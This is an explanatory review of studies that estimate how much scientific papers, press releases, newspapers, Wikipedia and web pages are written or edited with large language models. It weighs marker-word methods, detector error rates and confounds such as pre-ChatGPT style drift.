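Suppose 96% of papers contain a marker word. If the expected frequency is 92%, the formula gives 0.04 / 0.08, or 50%. If it is 94%, the formula gives 0.02 / 0.06, or 33%. In countries where most people are native English speakers, the observed frequency rose from 92% in 2022 to 96% in 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate an LLM share of 37%.

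The headline figure is more robust in one way. An estimate of 89% means that papers with no marker words were only 11% as common as projected. For the true share to be 50%, changes in how people write without LLMs would have to have made such papers 78% rarer than projected. That may be a small change in percentage points, though. If the projection was that 5% of papers would have no marker words, the correct projection would have to be 1.1%.

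Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. The simulation uses the correct human word frequencies, so it tests the arithmetic but not the projection of those frequencies. It also raises word frequencies equally in every LLM-assisted text, whereas real LLM use ranges from polishing one paragraph to writing the whole paper.

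Scientific style was already changing before ChatGPT, which could bias the projection. Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, tracked 135 terms that earlier studies had linked to LLMs and found that they began to rise steeply in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, while ordinary academic phrases stayed mostly flat. If the same is true of Holzwarth and colleagues' marker words, a straight line fitted to 2018–2022 rises too slowly, so the expected frequencies are too low and the estimated LLM share is too high. Translation and grammar tools spread in those years and may have contributed to the early rise.

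Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, looked for changes of trend in about 639,000 preprint abstracts. When they tested false break dates in January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, they often found a change in the same direction as the one in November 2022. "Across", one of Kobak and colleagues' ten common words, was a clear example. Hubarava and Ineichen don't say whether these placebo tests excluded the months after ChatGPT's release. If the tests included those months, the later surge would itself create apparent changes at earlier dates. November 2022 still produced the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons.

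Writing at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, shows both gradual and sudden change. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that most features of style had been shifting slowly for decades, while average word length barely moved from 1982 to 2020 and then changed markedly in the early 2020s. Drift before ChatGPT is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages, but it is a poor explanation for the whole rise, since Kobak and colleagues repeated their analysis for every year back to 2013 and found no comparable surge of style words.

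### People who adopt or avoid LLM words

Authors may also pick up LLM vocabulary and use it unaided. Yakura and colleagues looked for this in podcasts, using a classifier to select unscripted conversation because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. In their experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that favoured one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants used the chatbot's word in 58% of descriptions of new pictures and the alternative in 23%.

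So borrowing is real, but it cannot account for a word that became 28 times as common in abstracts as expected. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate, however, doesn't need such large changes. If human-written papers contained three marker words on average, scattered at random, 5.0% of papers would contain none. If authors then started to use these words just 10% more often, that share would fall to 3.7%, and the formula would give an LLM share of 26% when the true share was zero. Real marker words cluster, which weakens the effect, but a small change in many words can still add up over a long paper.

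Holzwarth and colleagues reply that changes in people's own vocabulary are probably smaller and slower than the effects of direct editing. The podcast data partly support this. "Delve" peaked in podcasts around mid-2024 and then fell below its expected level, while the estimated LLM share of papers kept climbing, although "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high in speech. Marker words also increasingly appear together. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, report that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in full papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. An LLM supplying both words at once would explain this more readily than authors picking up words one by one.

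Avoiding words associated with ChatGPT has the opposite effect. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) shows that "delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024. Researchers had named them as signs of ChatGPT in March and April. Less notorious words, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept rising. Geng and Trotta argue that the decline began because writers were removing the words, not because of a new model, since GPT-4o did not come out until May and would have taken time to affect abstracts. The timing makes this persuasive, though newer models that use different words may have prolonged the decline. Thelwall and Kousha's *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found the same split in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI, where some terms fell from 2024 to 2025 and others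 continued to increase.

If authors delete marker words from LLM text, word counts miss some of their LLM use. If they also avoid those words in their own writing, the frequency expected without LLM use is too high, which lowers the estimate further. Nobody has measured whether this avoidance outweighs the opposite effect, where authors pick up marker words from LLMs and use them in their own writing.

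### Differences in English proficiency

Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for 2025 range from 85% for papers with first authors in South Korea to 28% for those with first authors in the UK. These estimates use a smaller set of words that gives 68% for the whole corpus, so they are not directly comparable with the 77% for all full papers. Marker words include uncommon vocabulary such as "exacerbating", which fluent writers used long before ChatGPT. The share of papers containing at least one of the words rose from 72% in 2022 to 96% in 2025 for South Korea, and from 91% to 95% for the UK.

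A rise of 24 points in three years is hard to attribute to better English teaching, and authors who write in a second language have more reason to ask an LLM for help. But the size of the contrast is uncertain, because so few British papers lacked marker words to begin with that a small error in the projection has a much larger effect on the UK estimate (the standard error is 7 points, against 2 for South Korea). Kobak and colleagues also suggest that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

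### Comparison with other estimates

Kyle Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, estimated LLM use by comparing the distribution of marker words per 1,000 words across papers from before and after ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues argue that the resulting estimate of 57% for 2025 is too low, because the method assumes that human and LLM-assisted papers never have the same rate of marker words. This criticism is fair, but Siler also studied different journals and found large differences between publishers and fields.

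The AI detector Pangram gives a far lower number. In the January 2026 preprint *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran it on papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, leaving out the Methods. Pangram classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of papers from 2025 and in none of 1,000 papers from 2021.

| Estimate | Texts | What counts | 2024 | 2025 |
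|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Full articles, all fields | Surplus articles with two marker words | 12% | – |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Surplus abstracts with a marker word | 13.5% | – |
| Siler | Full articles, several publishers | Shift in the rate of marker words | 36% | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | LLM assistance anywhere | 52% | 77% |
| Richard She | 13 biomedical journals, without Methods | A passage classified as AI-written | Almost none | 12.4% |

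Definitions explain a good part of this spread. For 2024, the frequency gap in abstracts was 13.5%. Turning the gap into an estimate of the share gives 31% for abstracts, and counting assistance anywhere in the paper gives 52%. (The first figure comes from PubMed and the other two from its full-text archive, so a little of the difference may lie in the papers.)

Surveys instead measure the share of researchers who say they use LLMs. Holzwarth and colleagues say their result agrees well with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents used LLMs for writing assistance. The agreement is loose, because a paper with several authors can involve an LLM even if only one of them uses it, while someone who uses one occasionally may write other papers without it. Results from earlier surveys also varied a great deal with the question. In spring 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers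 told *Nature* that they had used AI to edit a paper, and only 8% that they had used it to write a first draft.

That difference between editing and drafting probably explains much of the gap between the word counts and She's figure of 12.4%. Pangram flags passages that read as AI-written, and in the test by Karr and colleagues it missed many abstracts that an LLM had only reworked. The choice of journals matters too, because the most selective ones had few flagged papers. The two methods give the same ranking of countries, with flagged passages in 32% of South Korean papers, 26% of Chinese ones and 7.4% of American ones.

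The figures for 2024 are harder to reconcile. She found almost no AI-written passages in papers from 2022 to 2024, yet Kobak and colleagues' lower bound for 2024 was 7% for abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and 10% for the specialised Nature journals. Either nearly all LLM use at such journals was editing too light for Pangram to flag, or Pangram missed heavier use, or the expected word frequencies were too low even for these journals.

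## Online writing: press releases, news, Wikipedia and web articles

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate counts a page the same whether an LLM wrote all of it or only revised it, so it doesn't measure how much of the web's text LLMs wrote.

AI writing is harder to measure on the web than in science. PubMed lists biomedical papers with their dates, but nobody has a list of all web pages. Most researchers use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of public pages about once a month. It misses pages behind logins, inside apps and on sites that block it, which rules out many major social media platforms. The pages it reaches range from essays to menus and login screens, and an LLM may have translated a page that a person wrote.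 Dates are often missing too. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. Counting pages also gives each one equal weight, no matter how many people read it.

### All public web pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of the archive's page captures. They ran an open version of Pangram on every page and a second detector, Binoculars, on pages that contained English.

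Visokay and colleagues used the snapshots from before 2022 to check for false positives. They had set open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old bilingual ones. The false flags clustered on particular sites, so page templates probably caused many of them. Pangram's commercial model flagged only two of 20,100 old pages, which is good evidence that the open model's flags were errors and not early AI text. The team estimated false positive rates separately by language, page length and type of site, and used them to correct the totals.

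The hit rate is much less certain, because Visokay and colleagues had to take it from benchmarks, where open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of AI text in other languages. The correction therefore nearly triples the flagged share of non-English pages. In the fitted model, Binoculars flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so the estimate depends almost entirely on open Pangram. For these reasons, the published margin of 22.9% to 24.4% is too narrow. The data cannot show whether the detector has become better at catching AI text or the web contains more of it, so the model separates the two by assumption.

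The differences between kinds of pages are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates were considerably off. The estimate was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov.

Using the same archive and open detector, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, far below Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% a month later. Part of the gap comes from how the figures were calculated. Bestvater and colleagues mention no minimum page length and did not correct for missed AI text. If all their flagged pages had at least 500 characters, the flagged share of such pages would be about 17%, and correcting for the detector's errors would raise it to roughly 22%. The rest of the gap may come from the detection threshold. Their threshold flagged only about 1% of pages from before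 ChatGPT, so it was probably stricter and missed a larger number of lightly edited pages. The 24% is therefore best read as an estimate of AI involvement, broadly defined.

### Complaints, press releases and job postings

For some kinds of writing, a nearly complete list of documents exists. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Stanford group's mixture model to 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,413 company press releases, 15,919 United Nations press releases and 304.3 million LinkedIn job postings. The table gives the estimated share of LLM-modified sentences. Small firms are those that posted at most two vacancies a year.

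| Texts | Human text from before ChatGPT | Latest estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.8% | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2.3% | 23.8% | September 2024 |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 2.9% | 16.5% | September 2024 |
| UN press releases | 2.5% | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| Job postings by small firms | 0–2% | 5–10% | October 2023 |

The AI-written share of job postings was 3% to 4% across firms of all sizes. Among small firms, it was 14.1% for those founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

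On test mixtures of complaints and press releases with known LLM shares, the estimates were 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points too high. This error is too small to explain the rise, but the level is less certain, as with scientific papers. Liang and colleagues say they cannot reliably detect heavily edited LLM text and suggest treating the figures as a lower bound.

In most of these collections, growth slowed sharply after 2023. Newswire's share was 24.3% in December 2023 and slightly lower nine months later. Companies that wanted to use LLMs may all have started by then, or text from newer models may be harder to recognise. Liang and colleagues checked the second possibility for press releases by replacing their GPT-3.5 reference text with text from a GPT-4 model released in August 2024. The estimates rose slightly but followed the same trend, so outdated reference text is unlikely to explain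 the plateau, though companies may also have learned to edit out signs of LLM use.

### Newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning it classified some passages as AI-written and others as human-written. Some of the coauthors work for Pangram.

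AI use was much more common in small newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles. Most writers of flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, not staff.

As a placebo test, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that those three papers published before December 2022, and it flagged five. This suggests that false positives are rare on national opinion pages, but it doesn't test local news, where most of the flags are. Local weather reports, for example, are formulaic and could confuse a detector. Some outside evidence suggests that the flags are mostly right, however. Advance Publications discloses that it uses AI for weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of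 them. In a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero's labels matched 78% of Pangram's AI labels and 98% of its human labels.

Pangram flagged 31.0% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8.0% of English ones. To test whether machine translation could explain the higher rate, Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation lowered Pangram's AI scores by 13% on average and removed flags far more often than it added them, so translation of human-written articles probably doesn't explain the higher rate. This also suggests that Pangram usually classifies a reporter's article as human even after an LLM has translated it, although the LLM chose every word of the translation.

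Newspapers rarely tell readers about their use of AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. They found no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. Some of the undisclosed use may be editing that few newsrooms would think worth mentioning, since a "mixed" label does not show what the LLM did.

### Wikipedia and government documents

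Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, made an early estimate of how many new Wikipedia articles were AI-generated, using the detectors GPTZero and Binoculars. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of German, French and Italian ones. If they also wrongly flagged 1% of new human-written articles, at least 4% of the new English articles were AI-generated, and more if the detectors missed some.

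Calibrating on old Wikipedia articles matters because programs wrote articles there long before LLMs. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, and that a single user generated over a million in the Egyptian Arabic edition. A count of "machine-written" articles would include these.

The 5% figure covers only new articles and dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to Wikipedia today. Visokay and colleagues give no separate figure for Wikipedia, but they place Wikimedia, which runs it, in the group of most heavily linked domains. In that group, 11.6% of pages contained AI text in August 2026.

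Governments have also started to use LLMs in public documents. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources, with a grant from Pangram. The average share of a document's text that Pangram flagged rose from close to zero in 2021 to 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones in early 2026. The rise was statistically significant in four of the ten sources, including the US Army journal *Military Review* (10%) and China's internet regulator (13%). The two countries' uncertainty ranges, 1% to 11% and 2% to 12%, overlap almost completely, so the pilot gives no reason to think that either government uses LLMs more. Independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text are also scarce.

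### New articles and websites

The best-known claim about AI writing on the web comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published in October 2025 by Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots. Graphite used about 43,000 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and May 2025. It ran a detector called Surfer on 500-word chunks and counted an article as AI-generated if Surfer classified more than half of its content that way. By this measure, AI-generated articles overtook human ones in November 2024.

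Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written and missed 0.6% of 6,009 articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. With these error rates, a flagged share of 50% corresponds to a true share of 48%. AI articles had therefore become roughly as common as human-written ones, but there was little evidence that they were more common. The miss rate is optimistic because it comes from unedited articles by one model. Graphite published its classifications but not the web addresses, so outsiders cannot run another detector on the same articles.

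Graphite has since replaced the study with one that averages three detectors and gives figures 3.3 points lower on average. One of the detectors is GPTZero, and *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?*, published by GPTZero, describes its makers as Graphite's partners. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the new study covers 55,400 articles up to March 2026. The share of new articles that were primarily AI-generated reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed around half since early 2025.

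Academic work on new pages gives a lower but comparable figure. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages from the Internet Archive and dated each page by its first archived copy. They ran Pangram on each page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from around zero before ChatGPT. Strictly, this is a share of longest paragraphs, and a page could be older than its first archived copy. Bestvater and colleagues also got 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, in the same July 2026 snapshot where they flagged 10% of all pages. Most of the gap between their two figures comes from leaving out old pages and pages without a date.

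Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles has levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of everything online is growing faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 before. If half of new pages are AI-written, the share of all pages will keep rising as old ones disappear, but the rise should slow as that share approaches half, unless pages turn over faster. The acceleration therefore suggests that AI writing is still spreading on pages that are not articles, such as those of shops and local businesses.

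### Pages published, found and read

Graphite's figures also show that the AI share depends heavily on which articles are counted. About half of new articles were AI-generated in its 2025 count, but Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports that Graphite classified 86% of top Google results as human-written, which leaves 14% for AI. The AI share of what people read could differ from both. If each human article got nine visits for every visit to an AI one, AI would account for half the articles published and a tenth of the visits. Graphite did not measure visits, but suspects that people see AI articles less often than their numbers suggest. Graphite sells search expertise, so it benefits from a finding that cheap AI articles do badly in search, and independent evidence would be useful.

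*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole sites by running Binoculars on 15 pages from each, which avoids much of the detector's unreliability on single pages. The method wrongly labeled only 0.12% of sites from 2014 as dominated by AI text. It gave this label to 20.9% of the sites in Common Crawl's 2026 snapshots, compared with 13.6% of the sites that Bing returned for 10,000 how-to searches in 2025. This gap is in the same direction as Graphite's but much smaller, and some of it may reflect the later date of the Common Crawl sample. For about two-thirds of the searches, the top 20 results still included at least one site dominated by AI text.

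Visokay and colleagues found a similar pattern in links. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group of domains, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group. Links are only a rough guide to what people read, but this pattern also suggests that AI text makes up a smaller share of what people read than of the pages online.

Graphite's sample supports the claim that about half of new, dated English articles are mostly AI-generated, which is far less than TechRadar claims in *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. For the public web as a whole, the best available figure is Visokay and colleagues' estimate of a quarter of pages with at least a paragraph or so of text. Neither figure covers social media, where many posts are also too short for open Pangram, which needs at least 50 words.
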